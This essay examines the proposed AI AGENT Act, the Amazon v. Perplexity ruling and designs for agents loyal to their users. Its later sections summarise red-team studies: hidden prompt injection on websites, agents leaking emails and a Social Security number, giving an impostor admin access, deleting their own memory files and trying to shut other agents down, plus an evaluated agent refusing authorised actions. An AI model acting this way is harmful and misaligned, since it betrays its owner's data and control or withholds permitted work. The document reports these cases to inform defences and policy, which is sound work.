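General-purpose assistants need no such licence in the United States. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a partial one by making access to large online platforms depend on registration.

### Which agents and platforms the AI AGENT Act covers

Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill is pending there and has the same main parts as the draft. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

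The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, applies to "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. The authority has set limits, and the user can revoke it. The platform can be a shop, a social network, a personal finance service or an AI service, and it is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The provider is whoever operates or offers the agent, including a user who runs one for herself.

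A shopping assistant that buys a kettle from a large online shop would be covered, but one that only recommends a mortgage would not, because it does not deal with a platform for the user. A shop's own assistant would be covered only if the customer had authorised it to represent her.

### The duties in section 3(g)

Under section 3(g) of the draft, an agent must:

- take reasonable care of the user's data
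- not act in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from her directions or reasonable expectations
- use her data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in its position
- keep real-time records of what it does for her and give them to her on request
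- not pass its authority to another company's system unless she specifically agrees and the recipient owes the same duties.

The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. These duties resemble those of a human agent. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, justifies them by saying that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards "must behave in a fiduciary-like manner".

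The draft is stricter about consent than agency law is. A provider cannot use a contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent" to waive or limit the duties, so it could not rely on a disclosure that nobody reads. But users who understand a conflict of interest also cannot accept it in exchange for a free service. The draft expressly allows providers to charge a fee instead.

The Act's ban on self-dealing is weaker than agency law's rule on secret profits. It refers to a benefit to the agent, which is software and cannot profit. The FTC, which would enforce the Act, would presumably read this as a benefit to the provider, but the text should name the provider. A breach also requires detriment to the user. A $2 commission on an overpriced kettle would breach the ban, but the same commission on a fairly priced one would do so only if it defeated the user's reasonable expectations.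 A human broker would be liable in both cases.

### Getting onto the register and losing a place on it

A provider must register with the FTC before its agents use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC may let it register by self-attestation, which means declaring that it complies. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, so a careless provider could apparently operate for that long before anyone checked.

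Certification is optional. A certification body must publish standards at least as strict as the Act's duties and periodically assess whether agents meet them. The FTC may not recognise a body that any single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A body with three customers that each supply a third of its income would meet the revenue limit, even though it would depend entirely on the companies it certifies.

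A certified provider gets a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the FTC must treat it as compliant until evidence shows otherwise. A safe harbour would go further and protect a provider that met the conditions even if its agent proved disloyal. Biometric Update's *US senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* notes that the draft creates no absolute safe harbour. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

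The draft is unclear about how many breaches justify deregistration. One clause lets the FTC remove a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, which could mean only once. Another attributes an agent's violations to the provider when they form a "pattern or practice", and a summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) refers to "repeat violations". Requiring a pattern is reasonable for careless mistakes, because any agent that makes millions of purchases will get some wrong, but one offence should be enough to deregister a provider that secretly sells its recommendations.

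The penalties would be much stronger than those for ordinary deception. The draft treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, which lets the FTC seek civil penalties for a first offence if the provider knew or should have known its conduct was unlawful. The FTC could also sue for refunds. Each affected user counts as a separate violation. If the million overpriced kettles went to a million different users, the $20 million needed to deter the scheme would come to $20 per user, far below the maximum penalty per violation.

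Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes only FTC enforcement in the introduced bill. State laws would remain in force unless they were inconsistent with the Act. The firm also notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, so it would not help the customer whose agent booked a non-refundable room.

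### Why access gives the register force

Large platforms would have to let registered agents do what their users can do, through interfaces offered on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The platforms could not give their own agents a better connection. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* compares this with the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the Federal Communications Commission made telephone companies let customers attach outside devices to the network.

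A platform may turn away an agent whose provider is not registered, but it does not have to. CyberScoop reports that the FTC could not bar platforms from dealing with providers that fail the standards. A deregistered provider therefore loses its right to enter, but a platform can still choose to let it in.

That could still be a serious loss. Suppose a provider earns $30 million a year from purchases on large platforms, and has a one in ten chance of being caught and losing that income for a year. Its expected loss is $3 million, which is more than the $2 million it would make from secret commissions on kettles. But if it could keep 80 per cent of its income by reaching the same shops without registering, the expected loss would fall to $600,000 and the scheme would be profitable.

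### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, are in a lawsuit over whether agents can enter a platform without its permission. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop for her. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as AI, in violation of Amazon's terms.

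Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised computer access, and on a similar California law. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising revenue, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for ads. If so, Amazon has a commercial reason to exclude the agents that serve shoppers best.

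On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems while the case continued. Mondaq reports that she relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 appeals decision about a company that kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, a shopper's permission was not enough without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

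The appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the court regarded the assistant as a tool operated by users. Perplexity used account information to instruct the assistant, but EFF says this did not give the company enough control to change that. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", and on 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

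Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on the question. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled only on the facts presented. Amazon may also have other claims. An agent that logs in from its provider's own servers might fare worse, since the provider would have more control over it.

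For now, an agent like Comet's can shop on Amazon in the western states without violating the federal hacking law or registering with anyone. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. The bill gives registered agents a separate means of access, so a provider that wanted to take commissions could avoid the register by using the browser. Congress could close this gap by applying the duties to every agent that acts for a user on a large platform, however it gains access.

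The ruling may also help providers resist claims of disloyalty. Perplexity won because its assistant counted as the user's tool, and a provider accused of betraying a user may want to argue that it too only supplied a tool. Other providers are likely to cite the decision, although the court was interpreting a hacking law and did not decide whether Perplexity owes its users fiduciary duties.

### Objections to the bill

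Platforms have a legitimate worry about security, because they must defend every new access point. Davis Wright Tremaine cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI acknowledged on the day Warner introduced the bill. The draft lets platforms set security standards and exclude agents that fail them. A platform must report each refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to correct the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal, and the FTC can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported. But the draft sets no deadline for deciding appeals, and a small provider might lose its customers while it waits.

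Certifiers also lack an accepted way to measure loyalty, and even a paired test misses a preference built in during training. The draft directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write technical standards, mainly for connecting agents to platforms, verifying their authority and recording their actions. None of these would define a loyal recommendation. Certifiers could still start with what they can already check, including the provider's contracts, records and use of personal data.

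The FTC would have to run all this with little more than a thousand staff, who also handle mergers and ordinary consumer fraud. Certification bodies could do much of the routine work, although the FTC would then have to supervise them.

The FTC's independence is a harder problem. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the agency's July 2026 policy statement showed its interest in the ideological slant of AI answers. A government that disliked an assistant's answers might threaten to deregister its provider. The draft limits deregistration to breaches of the listed duties, and a provider could challenge a decision in court. But a phrase as broad as the user's "reasonable expectations" leaves room for abuse.

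The presumption of compliance could protect providers that have done little to deserve it. The FTC has seen this with the federal children's privacy rules, which treat companies that follow an approved industry programme as compliant. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, which ran such a programme and sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 annual checks, and TRUSTe paid $200,000. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's privacy certificate were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He argued that dubious sites gain most from a seal, so they are more inclined to apply for one that is easy to get.

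Supporters can reply that certification gives small providers a predictable way to show compliance, and that the FTC can rebut the presumption. But the provider holds most of the evidence the FTC would need. A better rule would end the presumption and shift the burden of proof to the provider as soon as an agent failed a credible test.

### What existing certificates certify

The best-known AI certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI. The standard, published in 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibility and correct failings. Independent certifiers examine the company and usually issue a three-year certificate with yearly checks. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The standard sets no limit on bias towards sellers who pay the provider. A provider that documented its commissions from sellers, judged the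 risk acceptable and reviewed the decision every year could probably keep its certificate.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. The standard combines checks on a company's safeguards with technical tests, repeated at least quarterly, of whether an agent leaks data, invents facts or obeys malicious instructions. Certification therefore covers some of the agent's behaviour as well as the company's processes. But the tests are mainly about security and reliability, so an agent could pass them all and still favour a shop that pays its provider.

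Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab have worked on what they call loyal agents, including how to test loyalty and show it with a mark that shoppers would recognise. Such a mark would have to certify how an agent behaves. Consumer Reports buys the products it tests and accepts no advertising. A certifier that tested assistants through ordinary paid accounts would take no fee from the provider and would avoid the risk of being given a specially prepared version. However, Consumer Reports earns commissions when readers buy through some of its shop links, so it would have to keep that income separate from any assessment of shopping agents.

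| Certificate | Management process | Behaviour | Would it detect secret commissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | No | Only by chance |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes, mainly security and reliability | Unlikely |
| Certificate under the AI AGENT Act | Yes | Yes, but the certifier chooses the tests | If the certifier examines payments |
| Mark for loyal agents | Possibly | Yes | If it combines paired tests with a review of contracts |

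### Renamed, copied and home-run software

A human broker who loses his licence cannot get it back by changing his name, because the regulator tracks the person. Warner's draft removes the provider from the register but does not bar its owners from forming a new company and registering the same software under another name. The FTC could prevent this through its rules by recording who owns each provider and which model and system prompt its agents use, then refusing any new registration that matches a recent removal.

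Agents that share a model are harder to control, because hundreds of providers may build on that model and removing one agent does not affect the rest. If the model favours a particular shop, the fault lies with its developer, which may not be on the register because it may not offer agents to users. A deregistered agent can also still give advice and shop on smaller sites.

Removing a popular agent from the register would hurt the users the removal was meant to protect, since they might lose saved preferences and unfinished bookings. A regulator may hesitate to remove an agent with millions of users, which would make the threat less credible against the largest providers. Barring the provider from signing up new users would be a more credible first step and would give existing users time to choose another agent.

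A user who downloads an open model and runs her own agent counts as a provider under the draft, so she would have to register and would owe the duties to herself. The FTC could deregister her, but this would only cut off her own access, and she could still shop by hand or through her browser. As both provider and user, she has no reason to hide a commission, but if the model's developer trained it to prefer a partner's products, her agent may still favour them.

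## Designing an agent to act only for its user

Audits and registers apply after a provider has built its software. A provider can also design the software to make some breaches impossible. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* illustrates this with an agent that books travel and resists hidden kickbacks. Suppose a user asks such an agent to plan a week in Lisbon for under $2,000. Airlines, hotels and booking sites have a reason to pay for influence over its choices.

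### Six steps for a designer

Benthall and Shekman wrote their audit procedure for designers as well. Its six steps cover context, principals, best interests, conflicts between principals, loyalty, and care.

The context is the setting where the agent works, including its purpose, roles and rules. This step limits the duty, because nobody is a fiduciary for all purposes. The travel agent arranges trips and has no duty to advise on pensions, but it must follow the rules of its trade, such as those on passports and visas.

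The designer then identifies the principals. Here the traveller is the principal and the hotels are third parties. If her employer pays for a business trip, the employer may be a principal too, and the designer must decide whose wishes prevail. Benthall and Shekman add that her consent to the terms of service is not enough, and that the provider must also design the agent so that, as far as possible, what she agrees to is good for her.

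Working out her best interests is harder. The designer can study her past behaviour, ask what she prefers or measure how satisfied she is afterwards. Suppose flight A costs $320 and takes 11 hours, and flight B costs $400 and takes seven. The agent could score each flight by adding the value of her time to the price:

score = price + (value of an hour × hours of travel)

If an hour is worth $25 to her, A scores $595 and B scores $575, so the agent should book B. At $15 an hour, A scores $485 and B scores $505, so the agent should book A. The two flights tie at $20 an hour. If the agent learned her preferences from business trips that her employer paid for, it would probably set the value of her time too high.

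The formula also leaves out whether she can cancel. An agent that followed it exactly would give up a refundable fare to save a dollar. Benthall and Shekman cite a proof that optimising an incomplete measure of a person's interests can make that person arbitrarily worse off. No designer can list everything a traveller cares about, so the agent should ask when a choice depends on something it does not know.

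Even a clear request can conflict with a user's interests. If she wants a 35-minute connection at a large airport, an agent built to obey books it, while one built to serve her best interests might choose a later flight. Benthall and Shekman favour the best-interests model because instructions to a complex system are always incomplete. However, a provider could use that discretion to overrule users for its own convenience. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to warn her, then follow her instruction, using its judgement only on points she left open.

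When several people travel together, the agent has to combine their interests. Suppose three relatives rank their destinations as follows:

| Traveller | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Lisbon | Rome | Oslo |
| Father | Rome | Oslo | Lisbon |
| Daughter | Oslo | Lisbon | Rome |

Two of the three prefer Lisbon to Rome, two prefer Rome to Oslo, and two prefer Oslo to Lisbon. Majority voting therefore produces no winner, and better software would not change that. The duty of impartiality in trust law offers some help. It allows a fiduciary to treat beneficiaries unequally, but not out of self-interest or favouritism. If two users want the last cheap room, the provider could give it to whoever asked first, but not to a user because their booking earns the provider more.

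Benthall and Shekman divide loyalty into a general rule and more specific duties that suit the context. The general rule forbids designing the system to conflict with the principals' interests. Under the specific duties, the travel agent should, for example, collect only the data it needs and send her passport number only to companies that require it.

The duty of care requires the designer to find out what could go wrong. An agent rewarded for low prices might book a cheap ticket to a more distant city and have the user leave the plane at a stopover in Lisbon. The airline could then cancel the user's return flight. An agent tested only on domestic trips might fail to check visa requirements. Benthall and Shekman warn that completing all six steps does not guarantee that a court will find the duties met.

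### Removing conflicts instead of resisting them

Removing a conflict of interest is safer than instructing the model to ignore it, and the first step is to have only the user pay the provider. If the model were shown the provider's profit on every hotel and told to ignore the figures, the user would depend on the model following that instruction every time.

The form of payment matters too. A fee of 5 per cent of the trip's cost would reward the provider for booking expensive hotels. A flat fee would not, but the provider could still save money by searching less thoroughly. Cheong and colleagues consider it a breach of loyalty to secretly reduce the computing power available to lower-paying users. If a hotel pays commission on every booking, the provider can credit it to the user as a discount, which the agent should take into account.

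The provider should keep all other information about its own profits out of what the model reads. This includes search results that a supplier has already ranked by commission.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from both disloyalty and mistakes. The travel agent needs to know when the user is free but does not need to read her email. It could pay with a card number that has a $2,000 limit and works only for airlines and hotels. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a similar restriction in a simulated shop. When two customers matched a search but the tool returned only the wrong one, agents changed that customer's account and leaked her data. The researchers changed the search tool to require the user's street, which the server checked. If the user was truthful, the mix-up could no longer occur, and the agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer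 matched.

The agent should ask for confirmation before expensive steps. Suppose it makes a serious mistake in 1 booking in 500, and each interruption takes a dollar's worth of the user's time. For a non-refundable $2,400 room, the expected loss from not asking is $4.80, so the agent should ask. For a $15 bus ticket, the expected loss is three cents, so it should not. If the agent asked about every small purchase, the user would soon approve requests without reading them.

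Finally, the designer needs a fixed order of priority for instructions. Developers generally train models to put the system prompt above the user's messages. This helps providers prevent misuse, but it also means that a hidden instruction to favour a hotel chain can override her request for the best hotel. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions of this kind may violate the duty of loyalty. An order that suits a fiduciary would be:

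1. Legal and safety limits.
2. Restrictions on the service that the provider has disclosed, such as booking only flights and hotels.
3. The user's instructions.
4. The provider's default settings, where the user has expressed no preference and they do not harm her interests.
5. Text from websites, emails and other outside sources, which the agent may use as information but not as instructions.

Under this order, the provider can narrow the agent's job but cannot turn the agent against the user. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models sets a similar limit on the businesses that deploy them. But a model might not follow the order reliably, so the provider should also avoid instructing the agent to favour a seller.

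The system prompt should name the user as the agent's principal. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item labelled "Sponsored", but the label had less effect when the system prompt named a booking platform as the principal.

### What noninterference guarantees

Withholding sponsor data from the system that writes the answers can provide a guarantee called noninterference. Computer scientists have used the concept since the 1980s to show that secret information cannot affect what an outsider sees. In the travel example, q is the user's request together with the facts needed to answer it, and s is the sponsor data, such as which hotels pay and how much. An agent satisfies noninterference if, for every request q, every possible answer a, and all sponsor data s and s′:

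Pr(A = a | q, s) = Pr(A = a | q, s′)

Here A is the agent's answer. The definition compares probabilities because a model may answer the same request differently each time. The table gives invented figures for an agent choosing between two hotels.

| What the answering system receives | Chance of recommending hotel A when A pays | Chance of recommending hotel A when B pays | Noninterference? |
|---|---|---|---|
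| Request and sponsor data | 75% | 45% | No |
| Request only | 60% | 60% | Yes |

If the answering system receives only the request q, its answer is A = f(q, u), where f is the program and u is the randomness in its output. Changing the sponsor data does not change f, q or u, so it cannot change the probability of any answer. This reasoning covers every request, while a paired test covers only a sample.

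The guarantee fails if sponsor data gets in by another route, such as a search tool that lists paying hotels first. The user also needs records or technical proof that the provider runs the program it describes. Users have the same difficulty checking OpenAI's promise about ads in ChatGPT.

Noninterference also does not guarantee good recommendations. An agent that always recommends the first hotel in alphabetical order, or always the most expensive one, satisfies the definition. The provider still needs to test the agent's recommendations against the user's interests.

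Like a paired test, noninterference misses a preference the model learned in training. Suppose the provider trained it on bookings from a website that listed paying hotels first. People tend to choose from the top of a list, so the model may have learned to favour hotel A and may keep doing so after A stops paying. The preference is now part of f, so the agent still satisfies the definition, and the 60 per cent in the table could result from past payments.

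A stricter definition would include the sponsor data from the training period. Testing directly whether an agent meets it would require retraining the model on different data, which is expensive. The provider can more easily check the sources of its training data and compare the agent's choices with those of independent reviewers, but neither check proves that no bias remains.

### Agents that serve other people

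A hotel might be able to influence the agent without the provider's help by hiding text on its website, invisible to human visitors, that instructs AI agents to book its most expensive room. This technique is called prompt injection. Cheong and colleagues use "third-party capture" for cases in which an agent ends up serving someone other than its principal, often the party it is supposed to deal with on her behalf.

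Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. Each agent had a human owner, an email account, access to a chat service and wide control over its own virtual computer. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents served people other than their owners in several ways:

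- One agent was responsible for the leak of 124 emails that Cheong and colleagues cite. The list it gave a researcher contained only senders, subject lines and ID numbers, but it then sent him the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.
- Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly. When he asked for the whole email instead, it sent him the number along with bank and medical details, which Cheong and colleagues attribute to the first leak.
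- A researcher changed her display name to match the owner's. The agent detected this in the existing chat by checking the account's permanent ID. In a new private chat it accepted the name, deleted its memory and settings files, and gave her administrative access.
- A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that he could edit. He later added "holidays" with special instructions, and the agent tried to make other agents shut down. It also removed people from the chat server and shared the document with another agent.

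The agents also resisted some attacks. They rejected commands hidden in images and encoded text, and refused to forge an email's sender or alter emails on the server. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their results do not show how often agents fail. Their agents also had far more power than a travel agent needs.

Better engineering could prevent some of these failures. An agent that always checked the owner's permanent ID would not have accepted the impostor's display name. Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a more fundamental problem, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

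They also found interference by a model's provider. When one of the Kimi agents tried to answer politically sensitive questions, such as those about the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, Moonshot's service repeatedly cut off its replies with an "unknown error". Reordering the priorities in the agent's instructions would not have stopped this, because the interruption happened outside the prompt.

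### Separating instructions from data

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in text from outside sources. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent, then running on Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about 1 per cent of the time in its tests. Even that rate is dangerous for an agent that reads thousands of pages, and attackers can adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and attempts to bypass safety rules. They overcame most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

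A program that keeps instructions and data apart does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues describe a system called CaMeL, which divides the work as follows:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. A second model, which cannot take any actions, reads outside text and extracts items such as a room's price.
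3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each item came from. It blocks forbidden actions, such as sending the user's passport number to an address taken from a web page.

In CaMeL, a command hidden on a hotel's website cannot add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives the website's content. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes travel bookings, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That would mean about 70 more failures in 1,000 similar requests. This is a reasonable trade-off when the agent can spend users' money, although a provider competing on convenience may not accept it.

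Blocking commands does not stop persuasion. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes advertisements written to steer the AI agents that read them. It recommends that platforms adopt an "instruction integrity" rule that bans sellers from writing content designed to steer or hijack an agent. The rule would be difficult to apply to a seller that only emphasises facts it knows agents value.

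*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a test for the agent itself. If added text would not change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly, it should not change the agent's decision. A boast that a hotel is "the only sensible choice" should therefore have no effect, but a lower price may change the decision. This resembles noninterference, but the provider cannot achieve it by withholding the whole page, because the agent needs the price and the cancellation terms. The provider could instead pass only such facts to the model that chooses the hotel. A false claim that the hotel is five minutes from the beach could still affect the choice unless the agent checked a map.

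### Testing agents for loyalty

Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab began their work on loyal agents with a workshop in April 2025. According to Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, the organization's Ben Moskowitz called at the workshop for standard tests of companies' claims. Participants suggested independent audits and simulated transactions. The Stanford lab plans a handbook that would relate the duties of loyalty and care to business practice.

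*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report commissioned by the Stanford project, proposes that providers accept specific duties by contract and that testers check whether their agents comply. This approach avoids the dispute over whether providers are fiduciaries. A separate file would record the user's spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. In April 2026 Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that expressly accepted such duties. Suppliers of legal software, by contrast, often agree to act as a law firm's agent for limited purposes, which helps keep clients' information privileged.

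Greenwood tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in 47 scenarios with a contract that spelled out its duties. The model passed every test of whether it let the user confirm a transaction. A second model, used as a judge, rated its conduct acceptable in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. The failures included refusals to do things the user had authorised, so an agent can be too cautious to be useful.

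The test that matters most for loyalty, whether a seller's payment influenced the agent, applied to only three scenarios. The model passed all three, but an agent that failed half the time would pass all three one time in eight. Greenwood acknowledges that he selected the scenarios instead of sampling real requests and has not measured how much the judge's verdicts vary.

It also matters whether a model is loyal without being instructed to be. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs each case with and without instructions to be loyal, so testers can separate the model's default behaviour from the effect of the instructions.

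Negotiation is a harder test because the other side is trying to learn the user's secrets. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) created 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, deposits and private sales, and used software to check the agents' conduct against five duties: loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence. The AI models breached at least one duty in 48 per cent of the agreements they reached, with rates for individual models ranging from 18 to 96 per cent. Simple rule-based agents succeeded in 92 per cent of cases without breaching loyalty, obedience or confidentiality, so the task was feasible.

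When a rule-based agent revealed its user's limit, her share of the gains from the deal fell from 0.70 to zero. If the travel agent lets slip to a hotel that its user would pay up to $180 a night, the hotel has little reason to accept $150.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that standard training does not protect users' interests in such situations, but that training a model against opponents who try to extract its secrets can make it more loyal. The provider could also withhold the $180 limit from the model that writes to the hotel and have ordinary code reject any higher offer. The model then could not disclose the limit, whatever the hotel asked.

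## Records and proofs of what an agent did

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes for no more than $200 and then goes to bed. By morning the agent has bought them from shop A for $199. She suspects that shop A paid the provider, but the provider has almost all the evidence. Signed records and cryptographic proofs could give her evidence of her own on four separate claims:

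- She authorised the purchase.
- The provider ran the program it described.
- The record of what the agent did is complete.
- The purchase was in her interest.

Technology can provide good evidence that a user authorised a purchase and that a particular program ran. With help from outsiders, it can also support a claim that the record is complete. It cannot prove that the purchase was in the user's interest, because that depends on what the user wanted and what else was on offer. Even when records prove that an agent acted within its authority, they may therefore not prove that it was loyal to the user.

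### What the user signs

A delegation credential is a signed digital document that sets out what an agent may do for a user. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a scheme that Google announced in September 2025, and includes a sample purchase very like this one, with a $200 limit and a $199 pair of shoes:

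1. The agent drafts two "open mandates". One lists the acceptable shoes and shops. The other caps the payment at $200 and names who may receive it. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
2. A screen run by ordinary code, not by a language model, shows her the terms. When she approves them, it signs the mandates.
3. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs a description of the order. The agent then signs two "closed mandates" containing a hash of that order. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing one character of the text changes it completely.
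4. The shop checks the signatures, the hash, and whether the shoes and the shop are on her list. The company that holds her payment details checks the payee and the $200 limit before it releases the money.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the shoes had cost $201, the payment company would have had to refuse the payment. A shop must also reject a mandate containing a condition that the shop's software does not recognise.

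The $200 limit applies to each payment, so two $199 orders within the hour would both pass that check. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing a mandate unless the shop rejected the first order, but lets payment companies decide whether to block a second order. *Provable Authority* (2026) cites work by Lan and others that adds a rule enforcing single use.

A mandate's value as evidence also depends on whose key signs it. A bank or other issuer can vouch for a key that belongs to the user, or shops can trust the agent's provider to sign with its own key after she agrees. The key in the sample purchase is labelled as the provider's. A mandate signed with the provider's key proves only that the provider says she agreed, which is little use to her in a dispute with the provider.

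She may also change her mind before the hour is up. AP2 relies mainly on short expiry times and recommends that the agent give users a way to manage active mandates. The scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) can include an address in the credential where a shop can check whether the user has cancelled it. Under *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the shop checks for cancellation before anything else. It also checks a counter that must rise with every use, because a failure to rise suggests that someone has copied the credential. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that cancellation should stop pending actions too. Otherwise, a queued order could go through after she cancelled.

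An agent may pass part of its job to another agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent anyone who passes them on from expanding the authority they grant. The shopping agent could give a helper authority to spend $150 but not $250.

Mastercard and Google have developed a related scheme, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard calls a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, has received both schemes for standardisation, according to its chief technology officer, Kaushik.

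### Records that reveal tampering

The user also needs to know what the agent did between receiving her instructions and paying. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. The table uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Entry | What the agent recorded | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop A sells the shoes for $199 | None | 7c1e |
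| 2 | Shop B sells the same shoes for $179 | 7c1e | a90b |
| 3 | Bought the shoes from shop A | a90b | 42d6 |

Suppose the provider later changes shop B's price to $209. The hash of entry 2 will no longer match a90b, the value that entry 3 builds on. The provider can hide this by recalculating both hashes, but the last one will then differ from 42d6. Anyone who kept a copy of 42d6 can detect the change, but if nobody outside the company kept one, the rewritten log will look consistent.

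The provider should send the hash of each new log entry to the user's phone or an independent service as soon as the agent writes the entry. The hash contains no readable text, so the service can store it without learning what the user bought. In 1995, Surety, a timestamping company, began printing a hash of its records in the *New York Times* every week, which put copies in libraries it did not control.

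A hash chain cannot show that an entry was never written. If the agent never records shop B's price, a log with only the other two entries passes every check. Finding the omission requires a separate record, such as shop B's own log of the agent's visit. Under AP2, the shop, the payment companies and the agent can each hold signed evidence of a payment. But if shop A agreed a commission with the provider by email, only shop A knows about it besides the provider, and shop A has no reason to report it.

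An independent company could run a gateway that carries and records all of the agent's traffic. The record would cover everything that passed through the gateway, but not what the provider's staff arranged elsewhere. Many systems keep much less complete records. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, Amazon's Bedrock service for running AI models logs requests to them only if the customer turns logging on.

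### Which program ran

Song (2026) says in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of closed AI models cannot check whether the provider ran the advertised model at the advertised precision, what hidden prompt it used or how much reasoning it paid for. A provider could save money by substituting a cheaper model, or earn money by adding a sentence about a particular shop to the prompt.

Attestation by secure hardware would stop a provider from showing an auditor one program and running another for customers. When a protected server starts, a chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. The user's device sends a request only if the hash matches that of a version an auditor has inspected. For this to work, the hash must cover the system prompt as well as the model. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published an early design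 in June 2025 in which a server gets its decryption keys only if its software matches the expected hashes.

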